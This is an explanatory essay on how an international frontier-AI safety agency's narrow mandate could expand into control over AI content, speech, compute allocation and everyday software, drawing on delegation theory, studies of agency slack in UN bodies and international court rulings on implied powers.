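# How a frontier AI safety mandate could expand into broad control over AI use

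## What an AI safety mandate is and what it would mean for one to expand

An AI safety mandate is the set of tasks and powers that governments give a public body to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. Researchers and politicians have proposed international agencies with a narrow mandate to prevent catastrophes from the most capable AI systems. Such an agency's mandate might expand to cover how people use AI, including what a chatbot may answer, what people may publish with its help, who gets computing power and which everyday programs need approval. Some international organizations have moved far beyond their first tasks and others have kept to them, so a narrow initial mandate does not show whether an agency will expand.

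Outside the European Union, whose AI rules apply to its own market, no international body can yet make a company or a state stop work on a dangerous AI system. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the lack of a quick way to do this among the gaps in current arrangements. In late November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to develop a global framework within a year. An AFP report, published in The Express Tribune as *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream".

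### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change without anyone rewriting a rule. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of possible agencies, noted that the frontier models of a year before were already outdated and widely available.

Drafters have defined frontier AI in two ways. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the largest models, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, uses capability instead and sets no fixed threshold. Its definition also includes robots and "agents", systems that carry out tasks of many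 steps with little supervision. A capability standard stays current, while a fixed number can become outdated, but someone has to judge which systems meet the standard. Under an international treaty, that might well be the agency itself.

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, not everyday harms such as fraud or a biased hiring tool. California lawmakers have set a lower threshold, under which a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. An autonomous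 cyberattack that destroyed more than $1 billion worth of data would qualify even if nobody was hurt.

The wider phrase "frontier AI risk" covers more. The World Internet Conference sorts such risks into five areas, only one of which is catastrophic and existential risk. The others are misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, and social risks, which include effects on employment and education. On this usage, a charter that told an agency to "manage frontier AI risks" would put AI's effects on the labour market within its remit from the start, without anyone stretching the wording.

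### Charter, mandate and delegation

A charter is the treaty or resolution that creates an international body and states its purpose and powers. A mandate is what the body must do and may do under its charter or a later decision of its members. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law (under *Mandate*), whoever confers a mandate always keeps some control over how the body carries it out.

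A charter and a mandate differ greatly in practice. The United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, defines a mandate as any request or directive for action in the UN Charter or in a resolution or decision of the member states' organs. Since 1946 the three main organs and their subsidiaries have issued mandates through more than 40,000 texts, while the Charter has hardly changed. Anyone who wants to know what an organization may do therefore has to read its later mandates as well as its founding document.

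Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, define delegation as any case in which two or more states authorize an international body to make decisions or act, even if its decisions are not binding. Political scientists call the states the principals and the body their agent. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy*, also require that the principals be able to take the authority back. They call independent action that the principals do not want "agency slack", and they use "discretion" for the freedom principals deliberately give an agent to choose how to reach a goal they have set. A commander who orders a lieutenant to take a hill gives much more discretion than one who orders a frontal assault at noon.

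One invented clause will serve as an example charter, and later sections test it against the history of real organizations:

> The Agency shall prevent catastrophic harm from frontier AI and may take all measures necessary to that end.

The clause gives the organization almost complete discretion, with the added difficulty that its goal moves as the frontier of AI does. It names one subject and sets no limit on means. That combination is unusual under the scheme in *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019). *A Theory of International Organization* studies 76 organizations between 1950 and 2010 and distinguishes two ideal types. General-purpose organizations, such as the European Union, cover many subjects under an open-ended founding contract, and they work among peoples who share enough norms to interpret vague promises in the same way. Task-specific organizations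 can include states with little in common because they keep to one problem and spell out the bargain in advance. The example charter would combine the worldwide membership and single problem of a task-specific organization with a contract that is open-ended about means. The United States and China would be signing a vague promise without much shared understanding of what it meant.

Real drafts have a related difficulty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reproduces the opening article of a proposed treaty against artificial superintelligence. The article bans developing superintelligence. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce it, the article also bans activities that "materially advance toward" it "as described in this Treaty". How far the ban extends therefore depends on descriptions elsewhere in the treaty, whereas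 the example charter has no such descriptions.

However, an agency with a loose charter can still have little independence. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence but worked under constant pressure from the United States and other members of the Security Council.

### What can grow: subjects and powers

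A body's mandate can expand to cover more subjects, such as biological weapons, elections or chip prices, or to give the body more powers over the subjects it already covers. *International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks, Lenz and colleagues, 2017) describes political authority as the power to make collective decisions that others recognize a duty to obey. Many international bodies have very little of this authority.

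A body can have a broad scope but little power. At the yearly summits of the Group of Seven, leaders of large industrial democracies may discuss almost any economic or political question, yet Bradley and Kelley find at most a minimal delegation, because governments have granted the group no authority in advance. If an AI agency had the same standing, it could give opinions on elections or employment, but nobody would have to follow them.

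The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons covers only one class of weapon, but its powers are much stronger. Within that subject, its conference of member states can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority and may "take the necessary measures to ensure compliance" with the Chemical Weapons Convention. That wording is very similar to the example charter's, but the conference enforces the provisions of a convention, whereas the imaginary AI agency would prevent an outcome, however it might come about.

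Proposals for AI agencies already cover the full range of powers. Ho and colleagues list eight functions, from supporting safety research and building scientific consensus, through setting standards and monitoring compliance, to controlling inputs such as computing power. They divide these among four separate model institutions. An agency could expand from supporting research to controlling inputs without taking up a new subject.

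### Three ways of expanding

A mandate can expand when members amend the charter, when they or the agency's lawyers interpret its existing words more broadly, or when daily practice changes, one programme or guideline at a time, until everybody treats the new activity as normal. Each of these changes can add subjects or powers. The cases below are invented and use the example charter.

| Way of expanding | New subjects | New powers |
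|---|---|---|
| Formal amendment | Members add "and large-scale disinformation" to the purpose | Members add a right to fine developers |
| Reinterpretation | The legal office reads "catastrophic harm" to include a collapse of trust in elections | The governing board reads "measures necessary" to include licences for chip sales |
| Practice | Staff begin to score models for political persuasion in the yearly safety tests | National regulators start to refuse any model that fails the agency's advisory tests |

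Formal amendment is the easiest form of expansion to see, but outsiders who watch only for amendments will miss much of the growth. In *To Reform the World*, a history that begins with the International Labour Organization between the world wars, Sinclair argues that international organizations have expanded their powers without formally amending their founding treaties.

Founders sometimes leave details open deliberately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an annotated draft, would probably keep many details out of the main text. It cites as a precedent the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country later settled the specifics of inspection with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Filling in such details carries out what the members agreed to. It expands the mandate only when the new details reach matters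 or powers that the members had not handed over, and with a charter as open as the example, it may be hard to tell which has happened.

### Four places an AI safety agency might end up

The first worry is that a mandate could expand to cover content, meaning what AI systems may produce. An agency that has to prevent biological attacks could begin by testing whether models give expert help with pathogens, then go on to tell developers which biology questions a model may answer. California's law limits this kind of expansion by excluding from its definition of catastrophic risk any information a model gives that people can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than such a model.

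Extending the mandate to speech would be different, because the rule would then apply to what people say or publish. On November 24, 2026, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and warned of AI-driven falsehoods that weaken trust in political processes, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He did not propose that one agency handle both. But a government that wanted an existing safety agency to order the removal of false election videos could point out that his address raised both subjects.

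Economic allocation means deciding who gets scarce resources, above all computing power. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at an AI safety summit in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, so that every country would have a basic level of access. Shared pools may be a good idea, but they are also a development programme. A safety agency that ran them would be choosing who receives chips as well as which uses are too dangerous.

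A mandate could also expand to cover ordinary software, such as an accounting package with a built-in assistant. Billions of people already use AI daily, and Ho and colleagues thought it would be difficult in practice to decide which tools should stay freely available and which should come under national or international rules. If an agency set its threshold at the 2026 frontier and never raised it, the accounting assistant could eventually need a safety review.

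### Telling unwanted expansion from chosen adaptation

A mandate can grow without its members losing control of it. AI changes quickly, and a mandate that could never change might soon cover the wrong systems. To distinguish adaptation that members choose from expansion they do not want, it helps to ask who decided on the change, by what procedure, and whether members could refuse it.

California's law illustrates the answers to the three questions when the elected body stays in charge. From 2027 a state department must review the definition of "frontier model" every year and recommend any changes to the Legislature. The Legislature also wrote into the law that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be needed. If it extends the law to those models, elected members will have made the decision by statute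 and could have voted no. If the staff of the imaginary agency made the same extension in a technical guidance note, and governments learned of it when their companies received the forms, the rules would cover the same models, but the answers to the three questions would point to agency slack.

Majority voting makes the third question harder, because the test can show that members chose a change but not that they all wanted it. A state that loses a two-thirds vote has agreed to the procedure but not to the result, and its last means of refusal is to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from a treaty that caps the computing power used in training, which is shorter than most such agreements require. Finke also observes that states might sign the same treaty over different concerns, from human extinction to rising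 unemployment. A state that joined because of unemployment would welcome an agency's move into labour policy as part of the treaty's purpose, while a state that joined because of extinction would call it slack.

Members' silence is also hard to interpret, because a practice can run for years without a vote when a mandate has no review date. The United Nations found that more than 85 per cent of its active mandates contain no instructions on review or termination, and that members tend to renew mandates by default. IISD's *UNGA Strengthens Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review* reports that the General Assembly adopted a resolution on creating and reviewing mandates on March 31, 2026. It seems wrong to count silence as consent unless members knew of the practice and had a real occasion to stop it.

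The three questions are also only about what governments want. Bradley and Kelley describe delegation as a chain from citizens to legislatures, then to executives, and finally to an international body. If a rule against certain kinds of AI-made political speech had every member government's support and passed by a proper vote, it would count as adaptation under the test, even if many citizens had never wanted an AI safety agency to deal with speech.

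## Why international agencies widen their own tasks

International agencies widen their tasks when people inside them want to do more and member states agree or fail to stop them. Principal-agent theory focuses on the bargain between the states and their agency. Other scholars focus on the staff, whose training and beliefs may lead them to take on new work even when states supervise them closely.

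### What states gain and lose by delegating

States delegate to international agencies because an agency can do things for them that they cannot easily do alone. *Discovering cooperation*, a study of how international organizations change, lists expertise, time, resources, greater credibility and easier joint decisions among the benefits. Expertise would probably be the most important benefit of an AI safety agency, since few foreign ministries employ anyone who can test whether a model helps people make a pathogen.

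That expertise would also make the agency hard to supervise. Its testers would see the raw results for every model, while a delegate on the governing board would read the testers' summary. If the summary recommended adding political persuasion to the yearly tests, the delegate could object but would have trouble showing that the testers were wrong.

Governments can vet the people an agency hires, check its work and punish it when it goes too far, but all of this takes money or political effort. Hawkins and colleagues count that money and effort, together with the damage from unwanted action, as "agency loss", so members bear some loss even when an agency is perfectly loyal. A government will sometimes accept a small expansion because fighting it would be a greater burden.

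Monitoring an agency can also end up serving the agency. Jankauskas's doctoral dissertation used interviews in six organizations to examine who benefits from official evaluations of their work. Where member states controlled the evaluation unit's resources, interviewees described evaluation as a way to hold the staff to account. Where the secretariat controlled those resources, as it does at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), interviewees mostly described evaluation as a way for managers to steer the organization, defend its record and win over governments.

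Punishing an agency is difficult too. Heldt argues in *Regaining control of errant agents* that states' ability to rein in an agency depends on how they monitor it, how fragmented it is and whether their threats are credible. A powerful state may also punish an agency that stays within its mandate. Hall (2024), in *Moving beyond Mandates*, gives the example of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose head lost his post under American pressure after insisting on equal treatment under the existing treaty, with his inspectors checking the United States as thoroughly as other members.

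### How many members it takes to stop an agency

The voting rule affects how far an agency can widen its tasks. Suppose a scale from 0 (no tasks) to 100 (control over all software) measures the scope of an AI agency. Three member states want a scope of 10, 40 and 60, and the agency's leadership wants 80. Given two possible scopes, each state prefers the one closer to its own figure.

If overruling the agency takes unanimity, its leadership can keep the scope at 60. It could not safely keep it at 80, because all three states would prefer 60 and would vote together to cut it back. At 60, the state that wants 60 has no reason to accept a cut, and its refusal blocks the other two. If a simple majority is enough, the states that want 10 and 40 can outvote the state that wants 60, and the scope falls to 40. It goes no lower, because the states that want 40 and 60 would both vote against a deeper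 cut.

The agency has some extra room to widen its scope because overruling it takes effort. If each state regards that effort as equal to 5 points of scope, the leadership can keep the scope at 45 under majority rule, because the state at 40 will not start a dispute over 5 points and the state at 10 cannot win the vote without the state at 40.

But unanimity restrains an agency that needs permission before it acts. If an agency has a scope of 10 and needs all three states to approve new work, it will stay at 10, because the state that wants 10 will refuse. A treaty that requires consensus for every decision can therefore restrain an agency or protect it, depending on whether staff may start new work before members vote. The example charter says that the agency "may take all measures necessary" and mentions no prior vote, so its staff could start new work without one.

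### Expertise, conviction and the choices of agency heads

The calculation assumes that the leadership wants 80. Principal-agent scholars often make a similar assumption, and the political scientist Mark Pollack calls such bodies "competence-maximizers". In a passage Hall quotes, Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, two scholars of international organizations, give a less cynical reason for growth. Conscientious officials soon find that they cannot accomplish an ambitious task within the narrow limits states have set. An official whose job is to prevent an engineered pandemic may well conclude that companies selling synthetic DNA matter as much as AI models do. She would have a good argument, and a larger monitoring budget would not change her mind.

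UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organization, began moving into bioethics in the late 1980s, according to Littoz-Monnet's *International bureaucracies’ competence creep into bioethics*. Its Director-General, the biochemist Federico Mayor, worried that companies would patent the human genome. UNESCO's purposes include respect for human rights, so its officials presented the ethics of genetics as a human rights question.

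In 1993 UNESCO set up a committee of 36 experts, several of them Nobel laureates, to examine how to draft an international text. Governments nominated candidates, but the Director-General chose among them and prepared the agenda. Littoz-Monnet argues that outside experts help a secretariat by supplying knowledge it lacks, giving its proposals authority, making a political dispute look technical and winning it supporters in national ethics committees. Member states adopted a declaration on the human genome in 1997 and two more on bioethics in 2003 and 2005.

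It is hard to call this plain agency slack, because governments voted for the texts, though they did so after the secretariat had chosen the subject and its experts had written the drafts. The declarations were non-binding. UNESCO also considered a binding convention against human reproductive cloning, but members could not agree, and the organization dropped the matter in 2011. UNESCO had gained a new subject but little new power over it. An AI safety agency could probably issue guidance on AI-made political speech in the same way, long before it could order anyone to follow it.

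Agency heads do not always want to widen their agencies' tasks. Hall studied the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) through more than fifty interviews and the public record of its board. The General Assembly created UNDP in 1965 with no environmental task. Mark Malloch-Brown took over in 1999, when UNDP was short of money, and decided that it was working in too many fields. He disbanded its forestry programme and set out to cut the headquarters policy bureau from 250 people to fewer than 120. The board agreed and dropped the environment as a core priority in 2000.

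His successors reversed course. Kemal Derviş came to see climate change as a threat to development and argued this to the board, which in 2008 endorsed work on adapting to it. Helen Clark then made climate one of UNDP's top priorities. UNDP had no adaptation projects in the early 2000s and 193 by October 2013. Hall concludes that the board tended to follow UNDP's head both before and after the reversal, but she had no records of private meetings and could not rule out that governments had asked for the change there.

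Outside money also kept climate projects going, even under Malloch-Brown. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, paid for them, and he tolerated them as long as they did not draw on core resources. Outside funding may thus sustain some of an agency's work even when its head wants a narrower agency.

Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024), in *More control–less agency slack*, tested whether international administrations are less inclined to work around member states that control them more tightly. They measured member states' control over the administrations of eight major organizations and, separately, how inclined each administration was to work around its members. The more tightly controlled administrations were not always less inclined to do so.

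The three-state example can produce this result. Suppose the leadership now wants a scope of 30. Under majority rule, the states at 40 and 60 raise it to 40, the same scope that resulted when the leadership wanted 80. If a change requires unanimity, the scope stays at 30, because the state at 10 will not vote for an increase and the others will not vote for a cut. The leadership can then set the scope anywhere between 10 and 60. The choice of a head therefore matters most in an agency whose members find it hard to act together, as seems likely in one that includes both the United States and China.

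### Slack in sixteen UN institutions

Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack*, looked for features of an organization that are associated with slack. They coded 23 reports on 16 institutions by the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN's outside inspectors. They counted the World Tourism Organization as two cases, before and after a reorganization, for a total of 17.

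Nobody can observe slack directly across so many organizations, so the researchers inferred it from four reactions by member states: hiring an outside evaluator, setting up a monitoring committee, cutting the budget and cutting staff. An organization that had provoked at least two of these counted as a case of slack, and one that had provoked three or more received the full score.

They then used qualitative comparative analysis, which searches for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome, and found two combinations that together covered nine of the eleven cases of slack. In the first, the secretariat controlled hiring and promotion, and outside groups had wide access to the organization, as at the World Health Organization (WHO). In the second, the secretariat also controlled staffing, authority was spread across many internal units, and the mandate was vague, as at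 the World Intellectual Property Organization.

The scores that Heldt and colleagues published also allow a simpler count for each feature separately:

| Feature | Cases of slack where it was present | Cases of slack where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat controls staffing | 10 of 11 | 1 of 6 |
| Outside groups have wide access | 8 of 11 | 3 of 6 |
| Authority is spread across internal units | 6 of 9 | 5 of 8 |
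| Mandate is vague | 5 of 8 | 6 of 9 |

On its own, a vague mandate made almost no difference. The International Civil Aviation Organization had one but showed no slack, apparently because member states took part in its daily management and appointments. The Universal Postal Union had a precise mandate but provoked all four reactions. Its director-general controlled staffing and promoted staff without oversight from the members.

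Control over hiring was not decisive either. Managers at the Food and Agriculture Organization had it, yet the agency showed little sign of slack. Heldt and colleagues suggest that its heavy use of short contracts kept staff from developing a shared outlook, and that its precise mandate also restrained it.

All of this rests on a measure with a serious weakness, which Heldt and colleagues acknowledge. It detects slack only after members have punished it, and members also cut budgets because of corruption or a change of government at home. The measure also combines what principal-agent scholars call "shirking", when an agent does too little, with "slippage", when it steers policy towards its own preferences, so an organization can do badly on it without having expanded its mandate. The UN's trade and development body received the full score partly because inspectors found mismanagement and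 wasted expertise.

The measure of slippage also depends on which states' displeasure is counted. UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011 with support from Russia and from African and Arab states. The United States saw this as slippage and withheld its contributions, which reduced UNESCO's budget, but the states that voted for admission got what they wanted.

### What job postings show about leading states

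In *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, Liu (2026) used job postings to measure what international organizations work on. Liu collected 630,500 postings from 234 organizations between 2007 and 2024 and trained a language model to sort them by subject. A posting that covered agriculture, development and trade counted as one third of each. Averaging an organization's postings gives the share of its new staff's work devoted to each subject.

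On this measure, only about 60 per cent of the IAEA's tasks concern energy, which Liu treats as its core mandate. The rest include health, the environment and agriculture, such as using nuclear techniques to develop new seeds. This range of tasks is not evidence that the agency has escaped its members' control. Heldt and colleagues found little slack at the IAEA, and many members may want it to work on plant breeding.

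Liu argues that officials take the initiative in adding subjects but choose ones that matter to their organization's leading state, defined as the member with the largest economy. Interviews with 14 staff who had worked in 11 organizations, including the disputed cases of the IMF and the World Bank, support this argument. At the International Labour Organization, one senior leader was keen on climate work because "that is where the future lies, not these labor issues". At the Caribbean Development Bank, staff and many members wanted more private-sector projects, but Canada was not interested and the idea struggled. Gender equality, a Canadian priority, received increasing attention.

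For AI, the study used a difference-in-differences design. It measured how organizations' work changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then subtracted the change over the same period in 24 bodies whose work has little to do with AI, such as an African bureau for animal resources. This removes trends common to both groups, provided that the groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.

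The share of work on telecommunications and AI rose by about 23.7 percentage points in organizations whose leading state had made AI governance a priority. Liu found no significant effect in the other organizations exposed to the issue.

The figure combines AI with telecommunications because there were too few AI postings to study separately, so a job on broadband policy would count towards the rise. Liu also had to judge which states had made AI a priority, based mainly on mentions of AI in their speeches to the UN General Assembly. Liu made exceptions for the United States, China and Indonesia, coding them as putting little weight on general multilateral governance of AI even though they had mentioned it. The organizations that expanded included several European ones, such as the European Investment Bank and the European Banking Authority.

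Job postings, such as one for an AI policy officer, also describe the tasks of the person hired, but they do not show that any company or government will have to obey that person.

Organizations also narrow their tasks. After Donald Trump won the November 2016 election, the share of climate work in development organizations where the United States was the largest economy fell by about 26 percentage points relative to organizations led by other states. Across all American-led organizations, the estimated fall was under 9 points and was not statistically significant. In the three-state example, an election might move the state that wants 60 down to 30. The states would then want 10, 30 and 40, and the most the leadership could safely hold, even if overruling it took unanimity, would drop from 60 to 40.

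The role of money in these changes is less clear. Liu matched the postings of 90 organizations with records of contributions that donors had reserved for climate work, and found that more of this money in one year did not predict more climate work in the next. This fits the view that officials move first, but it fits less well with the history of UNDP, where new climate funds paid for much of the expansion. Both could be true if officials expand in the hope of money that may arrive later or not at all.

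### Who would push the example charter wider, and who would pull it back

The example charter would probably count as vague under Heldt and colleagues' coding rules, because it names a narrow goal but lists no concrete functions. Their results suggest looking next at who hires the staff, which the charter does not specify.

If the agency's head does the hiring, the strongest push for expansion may come from specialists the agency recruits for good reasons. Someone hired to test whether a model can manipulate its users will eventually find a result about elections and want to follow it up. An outside panel of eminent experts could then recommend guidelines, as UNESCO's panel did. Staff size may matter too. *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations* found that bodies with larger staffs were more likely to widen their scope and policy instruments during the pandemic.

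Other staff would resist the expansion. Officials on loan from defence ministries would have careers to return to and governments to please. Biosecurity testers with a long queue of untested models might resent every post that went to election research. Liu notes that staff numbers in international organizations grow by only about 3 per cent a year, so the staff for new subjects usually come from old ones. A head like Malloch-Brown could side with the testers.

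Among funders, the clearest pressure to expand would come from donors who pay for work adjacent to safety. For example, if a group of governments financed the regional pools of computing power proposed at the Barbados summit through a separate fund and asked the agency to run them, the agency would gain a unit with its own staff and income, which a later head would find hard to close. Developers might push for or against expansion. A company with the most capable models could favour extending the rules to smaller competitors but oppose extending them to its own consumer products.

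The United States has the largest economy, so by Liu's definition it would be the leading state in any agency it joined. If the US government cared mainly about biological weapons and cyberattacks, ambitious officials would have reason to expand the agency's work in those fields and leave employment alone. If it came to see the agency as a way to track advanced chips, they would have reason to hire chip experts. An administration that disliked the project could undo much of this within a year or two without any change to the charter.

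Liu's model has one leading state, but a frontier AI agency would have at least two. If overruling the secretariat required both American and Chinese consent, the secretariat could keep any activity that either government wanted to protect. For example, a programme on AI and employment could survive American objections if China backed it. The objecting government could still do what the United States did at UNESCO, where it stopped paying and formally left in 2019. If the United States left the AI agency, the agency's inspectors would probably lose access to many of the companies whose models they were supposed to test.

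## How far the law lets an organization read new powers into its charter

An international agency needs legal authority for any new task, even one its staff and members want. Under the principle of speciality, an organization has only the powers its members gave it for its purposes, whereas a state has general authority to act. The European Union's treaties include a version of this rule, called conferral. But judges also accept that an organization has implied powers, which its charter does not mention but which it needs to carry out its duties. *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), from the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, sets out both doctrines in a single paragraph. Like all the leading cases, it is an advisory opinion, which is a non-binding answer to a legal question from an international body.

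### A river commission and a ban on night baking

The classic statement of the principle of speciality comes from a dispute about the Danube. In 1856 European governments created a commission to keep the mouths of the river open to shipping, and gave it two years to do so. They kept renewing its mandate and twice extended its authority farther upstream. By the 1920s Romania denied that the commission had authority over ships between the ports of Galatz and Braila.

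The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), which served the League of Nations, reasoned that the commission was not a state and had only the functions its statute gave it, but could use those functions to the full unless the statute restricted them. Although lawyers cite the case for the limits it places on organizations, the judges ruled for the commission by nine votes to one, giving it the same powers up to Braila as it had further downstream. Romania kept the right to regulate moored ships and port services, while the commission could supervise Romania's conduct to ensure that ships of every flag received equal treatment. The judges had no record of the commission ever using this right of supervision, but inferred it as a "necessary corollary" of the commission's duties.

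A year earlier, the same court, the Permanent Court of International Justice, had considered whether the International Labour Organization (ILO) could regulate an employer's own work, in *Competence of the International Labour Organization* (1926). The ILO had adopted a draft convention that banned bakery owners as well as their workers from baking at night. Employers' delegates doubted that an organization for the protection of workers could regulate owners' work. The judges found it inconceivable that governments had meant to stop the ILO from proposing measures essential to protecting workers, and a ban might fail unless it also covered owners. The judges added that if governments had wanted to rule out such measures, they would have said so in the treaty.

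The ILO gained only a modest power. According to Hansard (1926), when a British member of parliament asked about the organization's right "to legislate over employers", the minister read out the Court's answer, which was only that the ILO could draw up and propose such legislation. Every member state remained free to reject it. An AI agency whose charter mentioned only AI models could cite the case to justify recommending rules for chip makers, but not to justify imposing them.

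### From essential powers to useful ones

The doctrine of implied powers took its modern form after Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, was killed in 1948. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to its staff. In *Reparation for Injuries* (1949), the Court held unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, and by eleven votes to four that it could also claim on the victim's behalf. The UN Charter did not expressly give it the power to claim for victims, but the majority held that an organization also has powers that arise "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

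Judge Green Hackworth wanted a narrower test than the majority's. *The doctrine of implied powers of international organizations* (Gadkowski, 2016) quotes his view that implied powers must be necessary "to the exercise of powers expressly granted". Under his test, an AI agency with an express power to test models could also store a copy of a model securely, because it cannot run its tests without one. The majority inferred powers from the organization's duties, so an agency with a duty to prevent catastrophes could argue that it may also control chip sales.

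Clark (2021), in *The Teleological Turn in the Law of International Organisations*, argues that the majority did not apply its own test of whether a power was "necessary", and accepted one that was only "expedient". The UN needed some way to protect its staff, but not necessarily this one. Judge Badawi Pasha pointed out in his dissent that the UN could have promised compensation in employment contracts and then claimed the money back as its own loss. In *Effect of Awards* (1954), the Court held that the General Assembly could set up a staff tribunal whose judgments bound the UN itself. The judges admitted that the tribunal's judgments did not have to be final, but left that choice to the Assembly.

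*Certain Expenses* (1962) went further. The UN had sent forces to the Middle East and the Congo, and the General Assembly asked whether the costs counted as expenses of the organization, which members have to share. The Court held that they did. The judges wrote that when the UN takes action "appropriate for the fulfilment of one of the stated purposes" in its Charter, the presumption is that it has not exceeded its powers. "Appropriate" is a much weaker word than "essential", and the presumption leaves the objecting state to show that the UN exceeded its powers. The Court's president, Bohdan Winiarski, dissented. He argued that the Charter's purposes were so broad that pursuing one of them could not by itself make an action lawful, and that the UN might sometimes lack the power to do something useful for peace.

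### The WHO and the legality of nuclear weapons

In 1993 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. As a specialized agency, an autonomous organization linked to the UN, the WHO may ask only about legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities. The judges therefore had to decide how far those activities extended, and in 1996 they declined to answer the WHO's question.

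The WHO's constitution lists 22 functions, all directed at "the highest possible level of health". The International Court of Justice accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and act to protect people if a state used them. But those effects would be the same whether the attack was legal or illegal, so the WHO did not need to know which it was.

The WHO's members had anticipated this objection. They argued that no health service could cope with the explosion of even one nuclear weapon, so the only real health measure was "primary prevention", meaning preventing the war, and that this required clarity about the law. The judges replied that the WHO could take only preventive actions that fell within its listed functions. They noted that a WHO expert group had called preventing nuclear war the only treatment for its health effects, but had then said that it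 was not the group's place to outline the political steps. An AI agency would be tempted to make the same argument as the WHO's members, because nobody could repair a catastrophe afterwards and almost anything might contribute to one.

The last function on the WHO's list, Article 2(v), is to take "all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization", which is very close to the example charter's "all measures necessary to that end". The judges considered this clause only together with three other functions that the members had cited, and found that none of the four had a sufficient connection with the question. On this approach, a catch-all clause gives an organization more means of pursuing its purpose but does not widen that purpose.

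The judges also considered how the UN system divides its work, with armaments and the use of force left to the UN itself. They reasoned that the idea of a specialized agency would mean very little if an agency could take up the legality of any weapon that affected its objectives.

Supporters of the request also argued that the resolution was valid because it had passed with the required majority. The Court treated voting procedure and legal power as separate matters, and a majority vote cannot make an act lawful if it is *ultra vires*, or beyond the organization's powers. Members can therefore act unlawfully even when they properly vote for a wider mandate, if that mandate requires an amendment.

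On the same day, the Court answered a similar question from the General Assembly, so it still considered the subject despite turning the WHO away. Henry Schermers and Niels Blokker, whose textbook Gadkowski cites, think the strictness of the WHO opinion should be interpreted with this in mind. Judges might well read an AI agency's powers more broadly if no other body could do the work.

### Reasoning from purpose and its critics

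Clark argues that before the Second World War, judges used an organization's purpose to interpret unclear text. After the war, they began to treat the purpose itself as a justification, accepting a power because it would help the organization reach its goal. Clark connects this change with the hopes for the new United Nations, and finds a bolder version of the reasoning in the early European Community.

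This method works best for an organization with one clear purpose, but few have only one. In 1960 the Court had to decide which countries were the "largest ship-owning nations", entitled to seats on an international maritime safety committee. It interpreted the phrase to include Liberia and Panama, which had large fleets on paper because they offered shipowners flags of convenience. Including them improved the organization as a forum for consultation but arguably hurt its other aim, raising safety standards.

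Purpose can also narrow a mandate. In the 1960s the UN General Assembly called on the World Bank to stop lending to Portugal, which still held colonies, and on international institutions to withhold assistance from South Africa under apartheid. The UN's lawyer suggested that the UN and the Bank should share the same objectives because they had nearly the same members. The Bank's general counsel, Aron Broches, answered that its charter allowed it to consider only economic matters. Yet a later general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, described the road to the Bank's expansion as "paved by enabling legal opinions" from its own lawyers, and no court had to approve those opinions first.

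The WHO opinion took a stricter view of implied powers than the Court's earlier cases, and legal scholars, including Nigel White, criticized it. The critics have a point about consistency. Asking the Court for an opinion binds nobody, and under the 1962 presumption the request could easily have counted as an appropriate way to protect health. The Court did not explain what remained of that presumption. But it seems to have been right about the larger danger. Wars, taxes and house prices all affect health, so an organization that could rule on the legality of everything that affects health would have no limit on its mandate.

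Jan Klabbers, a scholar of international organizations, thinks the doctrine of implied powers is past its heyday, at least in the more settled organizations, which would not include a new AI agency. According to Viljam Engström, the doctrine rests mainly on a finding of "functional necessity", meaning what an organization needs in order to work. Judge André Gros complained in 1971 that to invoke necessity "is to step outside the law". Gadkowski (2022), in *Limitations to the Implied Powers of International Organizations*, notes that neither *Reparation for Injuries* nor *Certain Expenses* defines what is necessary or essential. Elihu Lauterpacht, another international lawyer, took "essential" to mean more than important but less than indispensable.

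In practice, a dispute over whether a power is necessary soon becomes a dispute over whether something less intrusive would have worked. For frontier AI, that is a technical question, and the agency's own testers would usually know the most about it.

Gadkowski identifies some firmer limits. An organization may not use implied powers to replace the powers set out in its charter or to break fundamental rules of international law. In addition, no one may presume that an organization has powers that restrict states' sovereignty.

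### Who can go to court, and what practice can change

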